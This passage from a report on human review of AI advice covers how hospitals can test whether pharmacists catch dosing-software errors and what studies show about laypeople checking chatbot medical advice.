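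9. **Make the chief pharmacist responsible for the system as a whole.** Once a week, the chief pharmacist compares the current review times, override rates and typical doses with those of earlier weeks, and can switch the software off without asking anyone. If the average recommended dose rises by a fifth after an update, this person is much more likely to see it than a pharmacist who is working through 80 patients one at a time.

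## Testing whether the review works

The chief pharmacist can tell from the weekly figures that something has changed, but not whether the pharmacists catch the software's mistakes. To find that out, the hospital needs cases for which it already knows the right answer.

### A test with known answers

A basic test has four steps:

1. Choose past cases from the hospital's own patients. Two specialists who won't be reviewers settle the right dose for each case without seeing the software's recommendation. If they can't agree on a case, the hospital leaves it out.
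2. Run the software on these cases and make sure that enough of its recommendations are wrong. Mistakes that it really made are best, because invented ones are often easier to spot. Note how much harm each mistake could do.
3. Record what each pharmacist would prescribe without the advice and with it. The screen, the time per case and the interruptions should match those of an ordinary day.
4. Calculate the correction rate and the wrongful override rate, and work out the correction rate for dangerous errors separately.

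Pharmacists can give both their unaided and aided answers in one sitting if they answer first and revise once the advice appears. Most of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked this way, which shows which answers changed. But if pharmacists normally see the advice straight away, this would test a different procedure from the one the hospital uses, so the hospital should collect the unaided answers in a separate session some weeks earlier.

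Suppose a pharmacist has to choose between a standard and a reduced dose in 200 cases, and the software is wrong in 40 of them. There are eight possible combinations of answers:

| Pharmacist's first answer | Software's advice | Pharmacist's final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 116 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 28 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 |
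| Right | Wrong | Right | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 |

The pharmacist corrected 22 of the 40 wrong recommendations (55%) and wrongly changed 16 of the 160 right ones (10%). Final accuracy was 83%, higher than the pharmacist alone (75%) or the software alone (80%).

That result looks like a success only because the hospital filled the test with errors. If the software is right 95% of the time in daily use, the same two rates give an accuracy of about 88%, so the hospital would do better without the pharmacist's review. The hospital should therefore apply the two rates to the software's real error rate instead of quoting the 83%.

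### What the common measures hide

Researchers use many other measures of reliance, and most of them can be calculated from the same eight numbers.

| Measure | In the example | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 83% | Whether the pharmacist or the software deserves the credit |
| Agreement with the advice | 81% | Whether the advice was right |
| Switching after seeing the advice | 22% | That 30 switches were improvements and 14 were mistakes |
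| Overreliance | 45% of wrong advice | Whether the advice misled the pharmacist (10 cases) or they had made the same mistake already (8) |
| Underreliance | 10% of right advice | Whether the pharmacist stuck to a mistake (12 cases) or abandoned a right answer (4) |
| Relative AI reliance | 70% | Everything except cases where the pharmacist started out wrong and the advice was right |
| Relative self-reliance | 67% | Everything except cases where the pharmacist started out right and the advice was wrong |

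Schemmer and colleagues introduced the last two measures in 2023 to test whether a person can tell right advice from wrong or only reaches the right answer by coincidence. In 116 of the 200 cases, the pharmacist started with the right answer, the software agreed and the pharmacist kept it, so those cases don't show how the pharmacist uses advice. Relative AI reliance is how often the pharmacist corrected a wrong first answer when the advice was right (28 of 40). Relative self-reliance is how often the pharmacist kept a right first answer when the advice was wrong (20 of 30).

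Neither measure means much alone, because someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance, and someone who ignores all advice scores 100% on relative self-reliance. Both measures also leave out the ten cases in which the pharmacist and the software started with the same mistake. This makes sense in a psychology experiment, where nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect in those cases. The correction rate includes them, which matters to a hospital because the patient gets the wrong dose either way.

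For numerical answers, researchers also use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the software's. A pharmacist who starts at 2 mg, sees a recommendation of 6 mg and settles on 3 mg has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25. Again, the measure doesn't show whether moving was a good idea.

A hospital shouldn't use this research to decide what counts as a good score, because in 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were laypeople or online workers, often doing tasks outside their expertise.

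### Why an override rate proves little

Organisations often cite the share of recommendations that reviewers override as evidence that the review is real. But suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers each override 50:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 50 | 50 |
| Errors fixed | 40 | 5 |
| Right answers spoiled | 10 | 45 |
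| Correction rate | 80% | 10% |
| Wrongful override rate | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| Accuracy after review | 98% | 91% |

Without any review, accuracy would be 95%. Reviewer B makes the service worse and is hardly better than chance at finding errors. Someone who picked 50 recommendations at random would find two or three errors on average, and five or more about one time in ten. A monthly report of override rates would show no difference between A and B.

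An override rate can still expose a bad review if the organisation knows roughly how often the software is wrong. Reviewers who override 1% of recommendations can't have fixed errors in more than 1% of cases. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, they have missed at least four out of five errors.

The Polish job centres may be an example. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, staff changed fewer than one in 100 of the profiles that the algorithm assigned to jobseekers. That would be fine if nearly all the profiles were right, but if one in ten was wrong, staff corrected fewer than a tenth of the errors. The low figure is only weak evidence that staff agreed with the algorithm, since some managers had forbidden them to override it.

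#### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Clinicians, by contrast, often override hospital alerts, but many of these alerts aren't worth following, so a high override rate doesn't necessarily mean underreliance. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. At one academic medical centre, the review reports, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check found 92% of them clinically insignificant. A clinician who dismissed every alert would have been right about 44 times per admission and missed about four alerts that mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts.

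*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that dismissing false alerts can become a habit that leads clinicians to overlook true ones. This is the strongest reason to worry about a high override rate even when most overrides are correct.

Other overrides postpone a decision rather than reject the advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 1,243 appearances of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 59.6% of them, most often saying they would repeat the measurement. This is sensible after one high reading, and some of these clinicians may have followed the advice later.

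The pattern of overrides can be more informative than the total. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of them, with rates ranging from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. They overrode a smaller share of warnings for patients with the slowest breakdown (30%) than for those with milder slowing (39%), so they seem to have paid some attention to the risk. Almost all the overrides, 845 of 882, concerned patients who already had a painkiller of this type on record. Perhaps the clinicians reasoned that these patients had tolerated the drug before, but testing whether they were right would require checking what happened to the patients.

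Sometimes the problem is the alert itself. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert prompting physicians to verify a new patient's home medicines. It appeared if physicians opened the record before the pharmacists had finished their part of the job. Training physicians to take that alert seriously would have wasted time.

### How much a small test can show

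Suppose a pharmacist catches 12 of 20 planted errors. The best estimate of the correction rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. In other words, the pharmacist might miss most errors or catch more than three quarters of them. The calculation uses Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.6), n is the number of planted errors (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval narrows to 50% to 69% with 60 of 100 errors caught, and to 53% to 67% with 120 of 200. A colleague who catches 15 of 20 has an interval of 53% to 89%, which overlaps so much with the first pharmacist's that the hospital can't tell which pharmacist is better.

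Testing ten pharmacists on the same 20 errors produces 200 answers, but these are less informative than 200 answers on different errors. If the 20 errors happen to be unusually easy, all ten pharmacists will look better at catching errors than they are.

Wrongful overrides are harder still to measure, because even a low rate matters when the software is accurate. A pharmacist who overrides none of 100 right recommendations could still have a wrongful override rate of up to about 3%. By the break-even condition, a pharmacist who corrects 40% of the errors in software that is 98% accurate must override less than about 0.8% of its right recommendations. To show that the rate is that low, the hospital would need roughly 370 right recommendations with no wrongful overrides.

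### How planted errors can mislead

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. A pharmacist will probably catch a larger share of the errors when every fifth test case contains one than when an error comes up once a week.

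A pharmacist who knows about the test and expects planted errors may override more recommendations, whether they are right or wrong. The test would then overstate both how often the pharmacist catches errors in ordinary work and how often they override correct advice.

Slipping a few errors into the normal queue avoids much of this. The hospital's software makes 400 recommendations a week, so planting one error in every 200 would mean two a week, or about 100 a year. The hospital should tell the pharmacists that it does this, but not when. It must also ensure that no planted error can reach a patient, for instance by having the system block the order after the pharmacist answers. If managers use the results to punish individuals, pharmacists will learn to recognise the planted cases, and the test will measure that skill instead of how well they review real recommendations.

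Planted errors, even well-disguised ones, are only the kinds that somebody thought of. The hospital should therefore also have a specialist recheck a random sample of the recommendations that pharmacists approved. This would find real errors that the pharmacists missed, but slowly. Reviewer A approved 950 recommendations, of which ten were wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain about two errors.

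### What device makers have tested

A hospital probably can't rely on the maker to have done this work. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for evidence on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, and linked only 34 of the 1,357 (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Twelve had published papers, and for three the main outcome was one that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar stand-in, and a quarter had fewer than 100 participants.

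The title is somewhat stronger than the method supports. The researchers found trials mainly through registry numbers on the FDA's summary pages, so they could have missed studies that began after authorisation or that nobody had linked to the device. They acknowledge that they didn't look systematically for unregistered studies and had no comparison with devices that don't use AI. But *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, an earlier count, similarly found randomised trials for only six of 691 devices authorised up to 2023.

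Abulibdeh and colleagues also didn't record how independently each device acts or how closely physicians supervise it, so their count doesn't show how many trials tested a clinician and a device together. A hospital needs to know how the two perform together before it relies on review. A buyer should ask the maker for a correction rate and a wrongful override rate. If the maker has none, the buyer should plan to measure them.

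### Monitoring after launch

A good test result from before launch can go out of date if the software gets worse, or if reviewers check less or lose the skill they need for checking.

The software can get worse without anyone changing it, for example because a laboratory starts reporting a test in different units or the hospital begins to treat sicker patients. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment mostly failed to notice such a decline, so the hospital can't rely on its reviewers to detect one. Each month, a specialist could prescribe for 100 random patients without seeing the software's dose. If the software's accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, the expected number of errors would rise from five to ten. Eight errors could occur by chance even if accuracy were still 95%, so the hospital should check a larger sample before drawing conclusions from one bad month. The monthly checks should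 start at once, because problems can appear early. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis in which 6% of 950 AI devices had recalls, nearly half of them within a year of authorisation.

Rising acceptance may mean that reviewers are checking less carefully or that the software has improved. Suppose pharmacists accepted 94% of recommendations in January and 98% in June. If the monthly samples show that the software is still wrong 5% of the time, the pharmacists now override at most 2% of recommendations and so correct at most 40% of the errors. Acceptance doesn't always rise. In the study of painkiller warnings, clinicians overrode 40% in both 2020 and 2024, with slightly lower rates in between. Raees and Papangelis note that few experiments follow people's reliance over time, so it is hard to say which pattern is normal.

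#### Did AI make colonoscopists worse?

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

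*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). In examinations with AI, the rate was 25.3%.

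The paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compares detection before and after AI was introduced, which can't show that AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, midway through the study. This freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

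The paper's results give further reasons for caution. The fall was largest at the two centres that started with the highest rates, so part of it might be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. But the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the later group had a higher proportion of men, who tend to have more adenomas.

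Two other studies found no such drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, that share went from 28.3% before AI to 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it went from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment.

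This isn't quite a failed replication, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. Their result is also less reassuring than it looks, because for experienced doctors it is statistically compatible with a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

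Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a setup closer to the Polish arrangement. At one Japanese centre, half the examination rooms had AI for three years, and detection in the other rooms didn't decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates even improved. But a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and found invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention away from serious growths and towards trivial ones. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the two groups may also have differed in ways that the matching missed.

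So it is still unclear whether AI erodes this skill. A lapse of attention explains the Polish result about as well as a loss of ability does, and the remedy depends on which it was, because attention can return much faster than ability. The risk must also be weighed against AI's benefits. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that AI raised detection in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals.

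Because of this uncertainty, an organisation should measure how well its reviewers do without the software. It should run the first test before launch, since it can't recover that baseline later, and repeat the test perhaps twice a year. A pharmacist who can no longer work out a dose unaided can't independently check the software's dose, or take over when the software fails.

### What to do with the results

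The hospital should decide before the test which results would make it act. Otherwise, someone who wants to keep the software can argue afterward that catching 12 of 20 errors is good enough. The hospital might require the lower end of the interval for the share of dangerous errors caught to be at least 50%. A pharmacist who caught 12 of 20 would fail, but one who caught 60 of 100 would just pass. The right threshold depends on how much harm the errors do and what other checks would catch them.

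| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers make better decisions without the advice than with it | Withdraw the advice |
| The software makes dangerous errors that reviewers usually miss, and it can't work safely alone | Withdraw the advice until a new version passes the test |
| Reviewers catch errors in a quiet room but not on the ward | Change the review, starting with the caseload and the time per case |
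| Reviewers catch one kind of error but miss another | Change the display, or have ordinary code check for the errors they miss |
| Reviewers spoil more than they fix, and the software is good enough alone | Stop routine review and check samples instead |
| Reviewers fix almost nothing, even after changes to the review | Stop calling it review |

If the hospital stops calling the pharmacist's check a review, it must treat the software as a system that decides, even if the pharmacist still clicks "approve". It should tell patients that software sets the dose, meet whatever legal duties apply to automated decisions, and limit the software to doses where a mistake would be noticed quickly and do little harm. If no doses meet that condition, the software shouldn't set doses at all.

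## How well laypeople can check AI advice

A hospital can choose the pharmacists who review AI advice, give them enough time and test them with planted errors. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a headache is also reviewing AI advice when they decide whether to rest, see a doctor or call an ambulance, but nobody has chosen, trained or tested them to do it.

### What a layperson has and lacks

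A real check takes information, competence, time and authority. Laypeople are often better off than professionals on the last two.

| Condition | A pharmacist checking a dose | A patient with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The record, the drug label and the software's inputs | Their own symptoms, history and wishes, but often no test results |
| Competence | Training in the subject | Usually none |
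| Time | As much as the caseload allows | Often plenty, except in an emergency |
| Authority | Depends on the employer | Complete at home, but not over prescriptions or referrals |

Laypeople's lack of competence does the most harm, partly because it keeps them from noticing the other gaps. Suppose a student gets a sudden, severe headache during a film. The most important fact is that it came on suddenly, which can mean bleeding around the brain. If the student types only "I have a terrible headache" and the chatbot doesn't ask how quickly the pain started, the student won't notice that it should have. If the chatbot links to a hospital's website, the student can see where the link leads but may not be able to tell whether the page applies to this kind of headache. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI self-diagnosis, concludes that lay users have few independent grounds for checking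 a recommendation, which makes them easier to sway.

Patients know some things better than any professional. In the apixaban example, the record had no up-to-date list of the patient's other medicines, which the patient could have provided. The patient also knows whether they would rather risk a stroke or a serious bleed. So a layperson can often check the personal facts behind a recommendation and whether it serves their aims, but not the medical reasoning that leads from those facts to the recommendation.

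### Ten medical scenarios and 1,298 people

The example of the student with a headache comes from an Oxford-led experiment reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios, name the conditions they were considering, and choose what to do on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each scenario.

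In the 2024 experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
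|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | More often than people using a model | About as often as people using a model |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a model. For example, if a third of the people using a model had named one, about 47% of the control group would have. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

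#### Where the information went missing

The transcripts show that information was lost both from people to GPT-4o and from GPT-4o to people. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with people. At most 34.5% of those people put a relevant condition in their final answer.

The first loss occurred partly because people left out information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

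The second loss looks more like a failure of review. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were right. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were right. Picking from the models' suggestions at random would have been right about 34% of the time, so people could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

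However, better communication could have prevented only some of the errors in choosing what to do. The models alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time on average, so even a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have been wrong.

The participants weren't ill, so they had no pain or fear to impair their judgment, but they also had less reason to take care. They couldn't examine themselves if the chatbot asked about something the scenario didn't cover, but the scenario included facts that a real patient would have to notice first.

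#### Newer models

The three models are old by December 2026 standards. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on judging how urgently someone needs care. It disputes an earlier finding that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, recommended too little care in 51.6% of emergencies, and argues that the test format accounts for part of such failures. This may well be right, but the 2026 study had no human users, so it doesn't show whether people using newer models would describe their symptoms better or pick out the right suggestion.

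Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and its results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. People may well do better with the 2026 models, but a higher score for the model alone is weak evidence of that.

### When the chatbot asks the questions

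One remedy is for the chatbot to ask about important symptoms, as doctors do, rather than wait for people to mention them. This should reduce the first loss, but it may also make people less likely to check the answer, according to an experiment in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

One study gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock, with a list of firm requirements. An AI assistant either answered immediately or first asked two questions about the person's preferences. Each person saw three answers, two of which each broke one requirement. For example, the assistant might suggest a lock that the person could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

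| | Answer straight away | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Right answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Acceptance rose by about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, though they didn't report more trust in the assistant. They accepted wrong answers more often when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). Someone who has just discussed how to install the lock probably feels the installation is settled.

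Zheng and colleagues kept the number of errors the same in both groups, but real questions should make errors rarer. Based on their figures, the questions would have to cut the number of wrong answers by at least a quarter for users to miss fewer of them. That seems achievable in medicine, because many people in the Oxford experiment left out something important. A medical chatbot should probably ask questions, but its developers can't count on users to catch the remaining errors.

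Those errors may also be harder to spot than the ones in this experiment, where people only had to compare the answer with a list on the same screen. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement, but only one noticed a factual error that contradicted the assistant's source. Much wrong medical advice consists of factual errors that nothing in the patient's question contradicts.

### Giving up "I don't know"

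A pharmacist has to work out the right answer to avoid harm from a wrong one, but a patient may only need to realise that they don't know and ask a doctor. A layperson's best protection is therefore the willingness to say "I don't know", which AI advice seems to weaken.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so people who followed its advice couldn't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool.

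In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. The third also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, although the people with AI gave far fewer right answers.

The researchers then looked at whether money would make people more careful. Participants in some groups earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. With these stakes, confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it, so it still nearly doubled. In the fourth experiment, the screen repeated the payment rule before every question:

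| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Declined to answer, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, no money at stake | 28% | 11% |
| Answered correctly, money at stake | 27% | 16% |

The money helped a little. People asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Those with AI gave more right answers but were still much less willing to decline than people without AI. By these figures, someone with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and someone without it about 3 cents. In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, as it does above many search results, and people again almost stopped declining.

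When no money was at stake, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would have given on their own.

These results come from an extreme case in which the advice was nearly always wrong. Nobody has shown that people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right, and doing so would then often be reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't record whether people looked up answers elsewhere.

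### Doubting, checking and relying

A customer who doubts what an airline's chatbot says about refunds may not look up the policy, or may look it up and misread it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots offered by companies, hospitals and public agencies. It separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it against another source) from reliance.

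Nearly all the reviewed studies measured reliance, but few directly measured whether people doubted the answer or tried to check it, so it is hard to know what would help. Better links will do little for people who never doubt the answer, and another warning won't help those who doubt it but can't judge the source. Studies of these chatbots in real use are rare, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with similar tasks.

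General warnings have the weakest record. In one trial, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, and helped people find errors in three kinds of task. This makes sense for laypeople, who otherwise don't know where to look for errors.

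People can recognise some bad medical advice when asked to judge it. In a survey reported in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people rated 15 short chatbot answers, five of them inaccurate. Depending on the topic, between 42% and 77% disagreed that an inaccurate answer was accurate. They did best on heartburn and worst on two topics that can be far more dangerous, chest pain and headache with disturbed vision. People who felt confident about understanding health information trusted the advice no more and no less than others did.

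The survey probably overstates how well its participants check AI advice, since asking "is this accurate?" prompts a doubt that may never arise at home. The survey is also small, and the researchers classified the answers themselves without having a clinician check them.

### Laypeople compared with professionals

The closest comparison of the two groups is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 under a different title. In one experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. AI advice that was right for 10 of every 12 images raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. But when the advice was wrong and came with a written explanation from a language model, their accuracy fell by 21.1 percentage points.

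In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wider range of skin conditions. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. The lead author, Orson Xu, says that an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, whereas a less experienced user may treat it as part of the evidence.

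That account is sensible, but the contrast between the two groups is less striking than it looks. The physicians had to type in a diagnosis, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy couldn't have dropped by 21 points. The laypeople chose between two options, so they would have been right half the time by guessing, and their accuracy had much more room to drop. Better evidence for the account comes from 320 medical students who did the physicians' task and deferred noticeably more to wrong advice than the experienced physicians did.

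Both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. This result supports judging first more strongly than the heart-sound experiment does, since judging first made no difference overall in that experiment.

Other studies suggest that training reduces the problem without removing it:

- *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.
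- In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had started with the right answer kept it 64.6% of the time when the AI disagreed. When the wrong advice came with a supporting citation, they kept it only 35% of the time.
- A group of clinicians who were mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI in their own specialty.

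A professional working outside their specialty may therefore be more like a layperson than one would expect from their job title. A dermatologist who asks a chatbot about chest pain has some general training, but lacks the kind of detailed knowledge that helps them reject bad advice about skin.

### Compared with a web search or no advice

AI advice benefits laypeople if they do better with it than they would without it, even if they aren't good at checking it. For most people, the alternative is a web search, their own judgment or a long wait for an appointment.

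The skin experiment gives a rough idea of how accurate AI advice must be to help laypeople. With a language model's explanations, people's accuracy rose 13.4 points when the advice was right and fell 21.1 points when it was wrong. If those figures stayed the same, the advice would improve their accuracy on average as long as it was right more than about 61% of the time. People in the experiment did gain on average, even though they caught few errors, but they would have done better by accepting all the advice, which would have made them right 83.3% of the time.

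Xu and colleagues report that most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles. Because half of the images showed melanomas, accuracy on those can have risen by only about one point. The AI advice therefore mostly prevented needless worry among participants and did little to help them find cancer.

Partly trained users can gain a great deal from AI advice. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 students in which those with a language model found the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students probably knew which details to enter and could recognise a plausible diagnosis, so the result is weak evidence of how patients would do.

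The Oxford experiment compared people using AI with people using ordinary resources, and the AI users did no better. In a summary of the study, the researchers conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The results support this for naming a condition but not for deciding what to do, where the groups did about equally well.

Web search is also a weak standard of comparison. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that search results are often fragmented and inconsistent, and can increase anxiety by putting severe but unlikely conditions first. A chatbot can combine the information and answer follow-up questions. But conflicting search results show people that there is something to doubt, which a single fluent answer may not do. Blanchard and colleagues describe a car-shopping experiment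 in which people found AI search more satisfying than ordinary search even when it led them to less accurate decisions. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor way to find out whether a chatbot is better than a search engine.

The effect on people who would otherwise get no advice is harder to determine. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that studies of chatbots for self-diagnosis mostly recorded what people said they would do, not whether they followed the advice or saw a doctor. Some participants said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. This reluctance could protect them from bad advice, or stop them from following good advice when no physician is available.

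### What carries over to health, law and money

The evidence is strongest for health. In experiments, laypeople lost information in medical conversations, chose poorly among a chatbot's suggestions and followed wrong advice about moles. But the participants were responding to written cases or photographs, not making decisions about their own illness.

The drop in "I don't know" answers has been shown only for questions about films. Marcoccia and colleagues expect it in any subject where an AI readily gives a confident answer, since the effect seems to depend on having an answer available. That is plausible, but people may be more cautious about a lump in the breast than about a detail in a film. They were a little more cautious when ten cents was at stake, and nobody knows how much more cautious they would be if their health or savings were at risk. The experiment on clarifying questions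 also needs to be repeated with medical advice.

The closest evidence on advice about money comes from studies of purchases. In the used-car experiment described earlier, people accepted most of the wrong advice on prices, and the clarifying-questions experiment included renting an apartment and buying a car. Nobody in either study risked their own savings. Choosing a pension also differs from buying a car because a mistake may go unnoticed for decades.

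The evidence is least certain for law. None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate gave people a legal problem of their own to solve. A tenant facing eviction might easily make the same mistake as the student with the headache, for example by leaving out the date on the landlord's notice because they don't know it matters. This is a guess, but it would be reasonable to plan for such mistakes.

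Blanchard and colleagues also found no study that compared how carefully people check advice on different subjects within the same experiment. So far there is no evidence that people are more suspicious of a chatbot's medical advice than of its restaurant tips, though they may be, or that the extra suspicion would help them find errors. The developer of a health chatbot may still be tempted to rely on it.

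## Designing and regulating AI advice for laypeople

Medical advice that patients can't check has to be good before it reaches them. US law partly reflects this. The exclusion of clinical decision support from the definition of a medical device covers only software for professionals, so the FDA treats a program that patients use to calculate insulin doses as a device.

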